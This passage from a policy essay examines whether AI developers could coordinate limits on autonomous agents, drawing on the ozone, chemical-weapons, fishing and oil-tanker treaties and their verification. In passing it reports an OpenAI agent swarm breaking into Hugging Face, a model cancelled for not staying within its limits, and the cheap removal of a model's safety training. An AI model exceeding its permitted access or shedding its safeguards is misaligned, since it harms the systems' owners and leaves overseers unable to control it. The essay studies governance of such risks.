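Advanced chips have the fewest suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the leading AI chips, including those Nvidia designs. Industry estimates for 2025 usually gave Nvidia at least four fifths of AI chip revenue. Its share of computing power was lower, because Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres. China is building a separate supply chain around Huawei.

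Several companies train models near the frontier, meaning the most capable models. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, refers to four leading labs. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, argues that two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, now dominate and that the others will struggle to catch up. Google DeepMind, Elon Musk's xAI, Meta and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are behind those two. Ten companies probably account for nearly all use of the most capable models, though there seems to be no complete count.

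The software that turns a model into an agent gives the model instructions, carries out the actions it chooses and returns the results. Large companies sell polished versions, but the basic program is short. Researchers at Princeton and Stanford published a coding agent, mini-SWE-agent, whose core is about 100 lines long. A competent programmer can write something similar in a day or copy one of the many free versions.

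Deployers are the most numerous. In late 2025 OpenAI counted more than a million business customers and Anthropic more than 300,000. The two groups overlap and include many customers who don't run agents, but they exclude individuals and users of open-weight models.

| Layer | Approximate number of suppliers | What they can do about limits |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | One main manufacturer, a few designers | Refuse to sell, but they can't see what an agent is doing |
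| Frontier models | Under ten | Train the model to stay in scope, set terms of use, close accounts |
| Agent software | Thousands, many of them free | Build in permission checks and budgets, which users can often change |
| Deployers | Hundreds of thousands at least | Choose the task, tools, running time and approvals |

Deployers set most of the limits on a particular agent, so an agreement among them would need an enormous number of parties. Developers can partly make up for this when customers reach their models over the internet, because they can write limits into the terms of use and cut off anyone who breaks them. Four or five developers could impose a norm on most of the strongest agents this way, without their customers having to negotiate with one another.

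### What open-weight models take out of the developers' hands

Once a deployer downloads a model, the developer can't cut off access by closing an account, recall the copy or see how people use it. The deployer can delete the permission checks, raise the budget and let the agent run for as long as they like. They can also retrain the model to remove its safety training, as researchers did in 2023 with one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200.

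A defector gives up the difference in ability between the best open-weight model and the best closed one. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed by about three months on average. A year earlier, it had estimated the lag at about a year. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so the gap between American and Chinese models provides a rough cross-check. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) takes American models to be around seven months ahead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open, so the gap between the countries is slightly different from the gap between open and closed models. Overall,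 open-weight models seem to lag by three months to a year.

The lag limits how long the leading developers could slow down before others overtook them. Suppose that outsiders start L months behind and keep up their pace, while the leaders continue at a fraction s of their former speed. The outsiders catch up after

L / (1 − s) months.

| Lag at the start | Leaders stop | Leaders go at half speed | Leaders go at three quarters of their speed |
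|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

These times are probably too short, because outsiders learn from the leaders. In distillation, for example, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. If the leaders stopped improving, their imitators would have less to copy. But an outsider with enough chips could speed up. Finke considers a case where a country outside an agreement has just bought enough chips for the largest training run the agreement allows. The quickest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is around four months, so he recommends letting members withdraw at four months' notice. Most of the treaties he compares this with require longer notice.

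A norm of running only bounded agents would be easier to sustain than a slowdown, because developers could continue to improve their models. Open-weight models would then still lag behind closed ones, and a deployer who wanted an unbounded agent would have to settle for an older model. On a long research project, the loss in capability might outweigh the benefit of removing the limits. In fast trading, the deployer might accept a slightly less capable model that never waits for approval. The lag also only delays any particular danger. If a closed model first becomes able to run a serious cyberattack without supervision in January, an open-weight model may be able to do the same between April and the following January.

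### Why a developer might want limits

An accident at one AI developer can lead to regulation or lost customers for all of them, so each has some interest in its rivals' limits as well as its own. After a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He asked every leading developer to act as if the incident had happened to it.

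Developers may also compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described asking recruits who had joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they had turned down about it. Rivals then took more interest in the practice, he wrote, and customers sometimes had a similar effect. He calls this a "race to the top" but gives no figures, and the example is mostly about hiring. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that a company that tries to lead by example also pushes its rivals to build more powerful systems.

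Liability gives developers a further reason to ship agents with limits switched on, but it can also leave them less reason to stop customers from switching those limits off. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's proposal that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. Under that rule, if a customer removes an agent's limits and the agent causes harm, much of the fault may lie with the customer.

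Finally, a rule can hurt rivals more than the company that asks for it. The Blaze's opinion article *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) argues that large firms absorb compliance costs more easily than new competitors do. A required test costing a million dollars per agent would hardly affect a company earning billions, but it could put a start-up out of business.

But developers usually charge by how much their models read and write, so an agent that works through the night earns them more than one that stops to wait for a person. They also expect autonomous work to become a huge market. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was telling prospective investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

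The other obstacle is fear of being overtaken. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts AI with genetic engineering, where scientists agreed on precautions at the Asilomar conference in 1975. It argues that scientific rivals may be able to hold back, but commercial rivals rarely do. Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max while under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

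### What developers promised and did in 2026

The developers' staff described this as a collective problem. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, and some had doubts about slowing down at all. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one Google employee thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

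Amodei went further in September, saying that companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. According to Berkowitz, the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

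Their endorsements differed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from public use. His version is closer to a norm about deployment than Amodei's, although it would still let a company run unbounded agents internally. Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports that President Trump refused a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", while Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

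On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Amodei writes that the accord advocates steps similar to his evaluators. The accord doesn't require anyone to run only bounded agents.

Developers have since taken some costly steps:

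- Since mid-October, six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have had access similar to an employee's at Anthropic, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.
- Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It has moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 other employees, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports.
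- Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve later models, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.
- OpenAI has decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although rivals could learn from the figures. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) also reports OpenAI's claim that its September pause in training and evaluation came at a "real competitive cost".

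Anthropic's six-week delay is not trivial, since it is about a fifth of a seven-month lead. But UA.News adds that smaller-scale research continued and will make up some of the lost time. Both companies also kept releasing their most advanced models. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, from the Bulgarian news site Actualno, mentions that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in the same month as its announcement.

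The 14-day wait comes closest to a limit on deployment, because it restricts how a developer uses its own agents. For legislation, Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. The longer wait would apply to much more capable models, so the two are not strictly comparable. Still, Anthropic volunteered less than a quarter of the delay it would accept if its rivals were bound by it too, as one would expect from the free-rider problem.

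Theories about promises between states can help us judge how much weight these steps deserve. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes how a government can make a promise more credible by "tying hands", which means ensuring that breaking the promise later would harm it. A public pledge does this by putting a reputation at risk. But the gain from breaking the pledge may grow faster than the damage to the reputation, and the people in charge may change. Both problems apply to AI companies. Evaluators with inside access make a broken promise more embarrassing, but a six-week delay does nothing to prevent a rush once it ends. Anthropic also has new shareholders to satisfy, since it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November.

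### Who wants a law

Amodei argues that only legislation can ensure that every developer complies. His November outline would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also set safety thresholds for further progress and a speed limit on models that improve their successors. Public agencies or licensed testers could block a model. He opposes using a federal law to stop states from passing stricter ones.

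A few hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may surpass people and for developers to prove their safeguards are sufficient before going beyond each threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) explains that OpenAI wants common standards so that a company can be cautious without losing ground to rivals. Diario TI points out that the essay gives governments no specific role and doesn't name anyone to check compliance or punish a breach. OpenAI's chosen measure, perplexity, is also hard to compare between companies, as Pachocki himself has acknowledged.

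Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, which may improve the chances of some kind of law, but Trump could veto it. The prospect of a law might still influence developers. DuPont accepted a deeper cut in CFCs than it wanted partly because it expected stricter rules at home, and a developer that fears a ban has a similar reason to support a moderate limit.

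### Is any developer in DuPont's position?

DuPont supported a cap on CFCs because it expected to sell expensive substitutes to the same customers. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it could earn more from agents with strict limits, under a common rule, than it now earns from agents with few limits.

A rule can raise a developer's profit if it requires something that customers have to buy from the developer. Suppose an agent's work sells for $10 a job and costs the developer $4, leaving a margin of $6. Having a second model check every action costs another $2. If customers can get unchecked work elsewhere for $10, the developer can't charge more for the check, and its margin falls to $4. If all developers must include the check, the price might rise to $13 and the margin to $7. Competition would push the price back down, however, unless few developers could provide a reliable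 check.

Reliability may be scarce enough to make limits profitable for developers who can supply it. OpenAI had to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not stay within its limits, so a rule requiring proof that agents do so would favour the developer best able to provide it. Anthropic, which has always advertised its safety work, may expect to be that company. No developer seems to have published a forecast like DuPont's that a smaller volume of substitutes would earn more than the old product.

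If the rule requires a person to approve or check an agent's work, the developer gains much less, because the money for the review goes to the reviewer. The developer might even lose sales, because customers would use slower, more expensive agents for fewer jobs.

The companies also have more at stake than DuPont did. CFCs were only a small part of DuPont's business, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn nearly everything from AI. Google is closer to DuPont because it has a large advertising business, but it has not asked for a rule as detailed as Amodei's. OpenAI and Anthropic would not have to stop selling their main product, though, since a bounded agent can run on the same model. They would lose only the part of the business that depends on loose limits. That part is hard to measure, and it could become most of the business if the market for autonomous work grows as they tell investors it will.

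### What could replace the ban on trade with outsiders

For AI, the obvious counterpart to the Montreal Protocol's trade ban is to deny outsiders chips, cloud computing or access to models.

Chips are the natural choice because they have so few suppliers. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and Amodei supports tighter controls. Mowshowitz lists three bills that Amodei backs, the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security bills, which would strengthen controls on exports of chips or the equipment to make them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that Amodei wants better protection against the theft and unauthorised distillation of American models.

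These chip controls are meant to preserve a lead over China, and they would apply even if China carefully limited its agents. The Montreal Protocol exempted outsiders from its trade restrictions if they could prove they were keeping to its limits. To have the same effect, a chip ban would have to end for any country that complied. Otherwise the country has no reason to comply and a strong reason to make its own chips. China is large enough to do that and to supply others, much as it could have formed a rival trading bloc in CFCs.

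Chip denial would also work slowly. A chip can run for years after its sale, and a single server with eight advanced chips can run many of the large open-weight models. A ban can therefore prevent a defector from building thousands of powerful agents, but not from running a few. Governments would also need to track the chips, which is a separate detection problem.

Cloud companies could act faster, since they can close a customer's account within hours. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have a little over 60% of the world market, so a deployer that all three refused would still find a server elsewhere, probably at a higher price. The three companies would also lose paying customers, and they sell AI agents themselves. They would probably refuse such deployers only if a law required it or if they faced liability for what their customers ran.

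### Would a pact be a cartel?

If leading developers agreed to limit what they sell, they could use safety as an excuse to raise prices and keep out newcomers. Karpf raises a version of this objection, asking why the public should let the industry regulate itself while Anthropic is winning the race. China's state-run *Global Times*, which Alberto quotes, accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies".

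The objection has legal force in the United States. In *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight explains that courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal whatever their effects, including agreements that only restrict output. They judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A promise to slow down together could be illegal whatever its effects, and good intentions probably wouldn't change that. The firm cites a 1978 Supreme Court case in which an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous work. The court rejected the argument. Existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection.

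Amodei acknowledges the difficulty and says some kinds of coordination will need government support. Companies can take other steps without any agreement, such as admitting evaluators. Holland & Knight think a court would view a joint investment in safety research, with each company deciding its own timetable, very differently from a joint slowdown.

A norm of bounded deployment could also restrict competition less than a slowdown would. Developers could still compete on price and quality, and sell as many agents as they liked, as long as each agent had the required limits. A cap on running time would be harder to defend, because it is close to a cap on output.

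But the objection has some merit, because producers who gain from complying often do so at their customers' expense, as DuPont hoped to. The best reply is that a public authority should set the rule and let in any company that meets it, including one that publishes its models. A government can also take back part of the gain, as Congress did with its tax on CFCs. This reply answers the complaint about secrecy and exclusion better than the one about cost, since a start-up would still have to pay for the tests.

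### Scores for the second condition by layer

These scores apply the test of concentrated producers to conditions in late 2026.

| Layer | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Partly met | Very few companies control the supply, but they earn more when agents run longer. |
| Frontier models | Partly met | Fewer than ten developers matter most. Some might gain from a common rule, but none has shown that it would. |
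| Agent software | Not met | Anyone can write or copy it, and many versions are free. |
| Deployers | Not met | There are far too many, and those in competitive markets gain from loosening limits. |

Overall, the condition is partly met, because a few developers could impose limits on most users of the strongest models. If open-weight models caught up, those developers would lose that control over deployers, and the score would fall to "not met".

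## How violations of past agreements were detected

The three cases differ greatly on the third condition, how easily outsiders can detect a breach. CFCs mix into the world's air, where anybody with the right instrument can measure them. Outsiders usually can't detect a sealed shell of nerve agent until somebody fires it, and a fish caught above quota looks the same as a legal one.

### Tracing CFC-11 to eastern China

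Under the Montreal Protocol, governments report their own CFC production. According to these reports, the world had made almost no CFC-11 since 2006. A worldwide ban on nearly all production took effect in 2010. The gas still leaked from old insulating foam, but scientists expected that leak to shrink. They could check this by measuring the air at remote sites such as Mauna Loa in Hawaii.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that CFC-11 emissions seemed to be growing. The concentration of CFC-11 fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 parts per trillion a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017.

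To calculate emissions from concentrations of CFC-11, the scientists had to assume how quickly the atmosphere destroys the gas. They used an average lifetime of 57.5 years. The atmosphere held about 5.5 million tonnes, so it destroyed about 96,000 tonnes a year. Their more detailed calculation gave emissions of 54,000 tonnes a year for 2002–2012 and 67,000 for 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000, give or take 5,000. At the earlier rate, the total in the atmosphere would shrink by 42,000 tonnes a year, and at the later rate by only 29,000.

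A change in the winds could also have slowed the decline, because CFC-11 has to rise high into the atmosphere before sunlight destroys it. Montzka and colleagues tested this with models that included the actual weather of those years. They concluded that the true increase might be up to 50% smaller than their estimate, but that winds alone could not explain the measurements.

Two other observations pointed to new emissions in the northern hemisphere. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres had grown by 50%, which none of the models reproduced unless emissions rose. And after 2012, CFC-11 began to rise and fall with industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large quantities, as measured at Mauna Loa in autumn, when air from Asia often reaches it. Those gases had varied together since at least 2009.

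The extra emissions most likely came from new production that no government had reported. Old foam was an unlikely source because it would have had to release its gas twice as fast as 15 years earlier. The extra leaks should also have appeared first in rich countries, where builders had used most of the foam in the 1970s, but American emissions were falling.

Finding the producers required stations closer to them. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park et al., 2019) used frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. The concentration of CFC-11 at these stations jumps when the wind brings polluted air. Scientists can run a weather model backwards to work out which areas the air crossed, then find the map of emissions that best reproduces the jumps. Emissions from eastern China were 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year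 higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This increase came mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei and accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise.

In 2018, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, published *Blowing It*, with evidence from 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces that were using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. Executives described this as common practice in the industry. China's own inspectors were slower to confirm it. EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production* discusses a letter in which the Chinese embassy in London said that officials had checked 19 foam companies, found CFC-11 at one, cleared 12 and were still investigating six. They had also discovered two illegal producers.

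Emissions then fell quickly. The estimates below, in tonnes a year, include corrections for the winds.

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 | 7,200 |
| 2014–2018 (eastern China: 2014–2017) | 69,000 | about 15,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 | 5,000 |

China tightened enforcement after the discovery, which probably explains much of the fall in CFC-11 emissions. But in eastern China, emissions of carbon tetrachloride, which is used to make CFC-11, dropped a year or two before those of CFC-11. Production may therefore have started to decline in 2017, before anyone publicly accused the factories.

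### What the air samples couldn't show

Scientists published the increase more than five years after it began. They had noticed the uneven decline by 2016 and discussed it at conferences, but weren't sure whether emissions or winds had caused it. If the factories made a profit every year, they had earned most of it before anyone could respond.

Scientists also couldn't locate all of the extra emissions. According to NOAA, the American agency that runs one of the two global monitoring networks, the 2022 ozone assessment found that the source region is known for at least half of them. Few stations measure often enough near other possible sources, so the rest could have come from other parts of China or from other countries.

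The amount of gas the factories made is even less certain. Foam traps much of the CFC-11 that goes into it and releases it over decades, so only part of recent production shows up in air measurements. Estimates for 2013 to 2018 range from 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year. The extra gas still trapped in foam at the start of 2020 could have been between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes.

The extra emissions seem to have barely affected ozone so far, according to *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions*. In a scenario where factories had trapped large amounts of CFC-11 in foam and took another ten years to stop, the ozone hole recovered about two years late. Monitoring was slow compared with a factory's accounts but fast compared with the recovery of the ozone layer.

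There are other emissions that nobody has fully explained:

- EIA's *Scientists discover high emissions of ozone-destroying gases* reports estimates of unexpected emissions in 2014–2016 of 18,300 tonnes a year of CFC-12 and 7,800 of CFC-113. These depend heavily on how much old equipment still leaks. The picture for CFC-12 has since improved in China, where Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, found evidence of a successful phase-out.
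- Emissions of five rarer CFCs increased between 2010 and 2020, according to measurements at 14 sites that ChemistryViews describes. Three of the five are probably by-products of making newer coolants. The chemists know of no current process that would release the other two, CFC-13 and CFC-112a, and they couldn't tell where any of the five came from, as the ETH Board's *Emissions of banned ozone-destroying chemicals increasing* reports.
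- Measured emissions of HFC-23 exceed what governments report. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) shows members of the protocol still working on this gap and on finding sites for new monitoring stations.

Some of these gases may come from legal activity. The protocol doesn't restrict CFCs and related chemicals that companies use as raw materials for other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, put the typical loss at 3.6%, and 4.3% for carbon tetrachloride. Reported use for this purpose rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024. If the losses continue at this rate, ozone over the middle latitudes will recover in about 2073 instead of 2066.

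The exemption therefore probably does more harm than the illegal foam factories did, and it also makes cheating harder to detect. A gas in the air is evidence of a breach or an old leak if every sale of it is illegal, but if some production is legal, an inspector also has to rule out the legal plants as the source. Smugglers exploited a similar exemption in the 1990s, when they brought thousands of tonnes of new CFCs into the United States labelled as recycled. Importers could still trade recycled CFCs, and customs officers could not easily tell them from new ones.

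### Declared chemical weapons and hidden ones

A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has to declare its weapons and production plants within 30 days of joining. OPCW inspectors check the declaration against what they find. They count and weigh the containers, take samples and stay at the destruction plant while it is running. Their work on the declared stockpile ends when they have seen all of it destroyed.

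Civilian companies also declare what they do with chemicals that could become weapons. In the late 2010s the OPCW planned 241 industrial inspections a year. There were about 5,000 sites, so an average site could expect a visit every 20 years, although inspectors go more often to sites that handle the most dangerous chemicals. Inspectors can test samples on site with a portable instrument, or send them to at least two approved laboratories in different countries. To protect trade secrets, they can set the instrument to recognise only chemicals in the OPCW's library.

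Finding no violation does not prove that a government has declared everything. Suppose a country could hide a stock in any of 1,000 buildings, and inspectors visit 50 at random. They have a 5% chance of visiting the right building if a stock exists. If they initially thought there was a 50% chance of a hidden stock, finding nothing in the 50 buildings should lower their estimate only to about 49%. Good intelligence about where to look can greatly improve inspectors' chances of finding a stock, but it usually comes from governments with their own interests.

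In Syria, verifying the destruction of declared chemical weapons was much easier than checking for undeclared ones. After joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships had removed all of them by June 2014, despite a civil war, and foreign plants destroyed the last in January 2016. The OPCW spent more than a decade trying to establish whether the declaration was complete. Syria amended it around 20 times. Inspectors' samples revealed agents Syria hadn't declared, and evidence showed that it had made nerve agent at a plant it had described as never used. Of the 26 problems the OPCW identified, 19 were still unresolved when President Assad's government fell in December 2024.

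Syria's new government let inspectors visit places that Assad's government had kept closed to them. In 2025 the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might be linked to the chemical programme. Assad's government had declared about two dozen. Inspectors visited some of the suspected sites that year, took samples and collected thousands of documents. A suspected site may turn out to be an empty office, so the number is weak evidence of how many weapons remained. But it suggests that a government could satisfy inspectors about everything it had declared while leaving most of the programme undeclared.

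Libya is a clearer example. It joined in 2004 and began destroying its declared mustard gas under inspection. After rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, a new government revealed several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard that he had hidden. In both countries, outsiders learned most about the hidden part of the programme when the people hiding it lost power.

### Who used the gas, and who will ask

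Using a chemical weapon is much harder to conceal than storing one, because use leaves victims, craters and residues. In August 2013, United Nations inspectors who were already in Damascus collected blood and soil samples after an attack on the suburb of Ghouta and confirmed that the weapon was sarin. After a 2017 attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, investigators found impurities in the sarin that matched an ingredient from the stockpile Syria had declared.

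Naming the attacker took longer, partly for political reasons. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team that had blamed Syria for Khan Shaykhun. In June 2018, members of the convention voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify attackers itself. In January 2023, the OPCW blamed the Syrian air force for a chlorine attack that had killed 43 people in Douma in April 2018. Syria lost its vote in the OPCW in 2021 as the formal penalty for its violations. In Ukraine, the OPCW has no mandate to name whoever released the tear gas it found.

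The convention's stronger tool for finding hidden stocks is the "challenge inspection", which any member can demand at any place in another member's territory. The accused government can shield unrelated secrets but has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. No member appears ever to have requested one, although the United States has accused several other members of keeping or developing chemical weapons.

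A government has good reasons to hesitate before requesting a challenge inspection. It might have to reveal how it knows where to look. The accused could move the weapons before inspectors reach the building, and a search that finds nothing would embarrass the accuser and make the accused look innocent. The accused might also demand an inspection in return. Perhaps the threat of a challenge deters some violators anyway, but it must be weak after almost 30 years without a single request.

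### A boat on radar and the fish in its hold

Fishing boats are large, made of metal and often far from anything else, so satellites can find them. Many broadcast their position by radio to avoid collisions. Radar satellites can spot boats that have switched this signal off, even through cloud and at night.

In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, Paolo and colleagues (2024) trained software to recognise ships and offshore structures in satellite images taken from 2017 to 2021, then checked which ships had been broadcasting their positions. About three quarters of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking data, compared with 21% to 30% of transport and energy vessels. The radar images showed roughly seven fishing boats in Asia for every one in Europe, although public data had suggested that the two continents had similar amounts of fishing.

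Most of the untracked boats may have been fishing legally. Many countries don't require smaller vessels to broadcast their position, and some track their fleets through private systems. The satellite radar also missed most boats under about 15 metres and didn't cover most of the high seas. It typically passed over the areas it did cover every 6 to 12 days. If a boat spends one day in a closed area and the satellite passes every six days, the chance of a picture is about one in six. Over ten such trips, the chance of at least one picture is 84%, but a picture doesn't give the boat's name.

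Satellites are best at detecting illegal fishing in waters where the boats have no right to be. After the United Nations banned foreign fishing in North Korean waters in 2017, researchers combined several kinds of satellite image and found more than 900 boats of Chinese origin there that year. That count was good evidence of a breach by itself. The researchers also estimated, based on similar boats elsewhere, that the boats had caught over 160,000 tonnes of squid in two years.

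A catch quota is much harder to check from space, because satellite images don't show how much a boat has caught. Soviet whaling was an extreme case. From the late 1940s to the early 1970s, Soviet fleets killed more than 48,000 humpback whales in the southern hemisphere and reported about 2,700. Other whalers knew where the enormous Soviet factory ships were, but the only inspectors on board were Soviet officials. The true figures came out in the 1990s, when Russian scientists published records they had kept.

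Authorities can count fish when boats land them, but not those that crews throw back dead because they are too small or over quota. Cameras on deck help to detect these discards. After New Zealand installed them on 127 boats, crews reported 46% more discarded fish and nearly seven times as many dolphins caught by accident. These comparisons cover a short period and the dolphin numbers are small, but the crews were probably doing much the same as before and reporting more of it. Most of the world's boats have neither a camera nor an independent observer.

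### Oil tankers under two kinds of rule

Whether outsiders can see a violation also depends on how the rule describes it. Ronald Mitchell (1994) showed this in *Regime Design Matters*, a study of oil tankers. After delivering its cargo, a tanker used to fill some of its empty tanks with seawater to stay stable. The crew later pumped the dirty water overboard, along with water from washing the tanks. This released far more oil in a normal year than accidents did.

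Governments at first limited the oil that tankers could discharge. From 1954 a treaty restricted how oily the discharged water could be near coasts, and a later version capped the total oil for each voyage at 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity. A tanker that could carry 150,000 tonnes could therefore release 10 tonnes of oil, but nobody was there to measure it. Aerial photographs might show a slick but not which ship had made it, and even a ship at the head of a slick might have stayed within its limit. Outside coastal waters, only the country where the ship was registered could prosecute, and it had little interest in doing so.

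Agreements in 1973 and 1978 added rules about equipment. Large new tankers needed separate tanks for seawater, so that it never touched the oil. Many older tankers had to install either separate tanks or a system that washed the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of water. Mitchell found that by the end of 1991, 94% of tankers built before 1980 had the required equipment, as did 98% of newer ones. He had no such figure for the discharge limits, because nobody had measured most discharges, but surveys by oil companies in the 1970s showed that many tankers exceeded the limits.

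The difference is striking because separate tanks cost more than keeping oily water on board. They raised the price of a ship, took up cargo space and saved no oil, while a crew that kept its oily water could recover some of the oil. High oil prices may explain why owners accepted washing tanks with crude oil, which also recovers cargo, but not why they paid for separate tanks.

Mitchell argues that leaving out a required tank was difficult and easy to detect. An owner needed the cooperation of a shipyard, an insurer and the private society that certifies ships. Any port could then check the certificate or inspect the ship, and could detain a tanker that failed, which costs an owner a great deal for each day in port. The equipment rule also took the decision to comply away from the captain, who could break the discharge rule alone and at night.

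Equipment helps only if using it is easier than avoiding it. An oil tanker with separate tanks for seawater has no reason to put seawater in its oil tanks. Ships also need a filter for the oily water that collects in the engine room, but crews can bypass it with a hidden pipe. Princess Cruises agreed in 2016 to pay $40 million after an engineer reported such a pipe on one of its ships. An inspector who checked only that the filter worked might have missed the pipe.

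### When inspection gives away too much

An oil company loses little when a port inspector looks at its tanks, but an army can lose a lot from an inspection, because inspectors who can confirm that a base contains no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this risk is the main obstacle to limiting weapons. They reason that fear of cheating can't explain why arms control agreements are rare, because a state could remove that fear by letting the other side inspect.

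In their model, one state could arm in secret and another wants to prevent it. Let λ be the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period, and τ the chance that the other state detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. Arming costs k and, if it works, brings a gain of G compared with being caught and punished. An agreement saves both sides the cost of an arms race or war, and this saving, S, is the most that the other state can offer as a reward for compliance. If we leave out the discount for delay, an agreement can hold when

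(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λG − k.

Suppose that λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1. The temptation on the right is then 5. If spies and satellites alone give a τ of 0.2, the left side is 2.8 and the agreement fails. Inspections that raise τ to 0.6 bring the left side to 6.4, and the agreement holds. But if the inspectors' discoveries would also let their government gain 8 by attacking, it would have to keep at least 8 of the 10 for the agreement to be worth honouring, leaving only 2 as a reward. The left side would drop to about 1.3, and the agreement would fail again. This last step simplifies the full model, but it shows how inspections can make violations easier to detect while also making an attack more attractive.

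Coe and Vaynman apply the argument to three periods that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s, they argue, because it believed the United States would use the inspectors' findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure of what Germany was doing. The great powers could agree to limit only their largest warships, which spies could count. In the Cold War, most agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside.

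Saddam may also have obstructed inspectors because he wanted Iran to believe that he might still have chemical weapons, and that motive would remain even if the inspectors kept every secret. Still, the argument fits the limits that the Chemical Weapons Convention places on what inspectors can learn. It may also help explain why China could tolerate the monitoring that exposed its foam factories, since air samples from a Korean island reveal very little else about the country.

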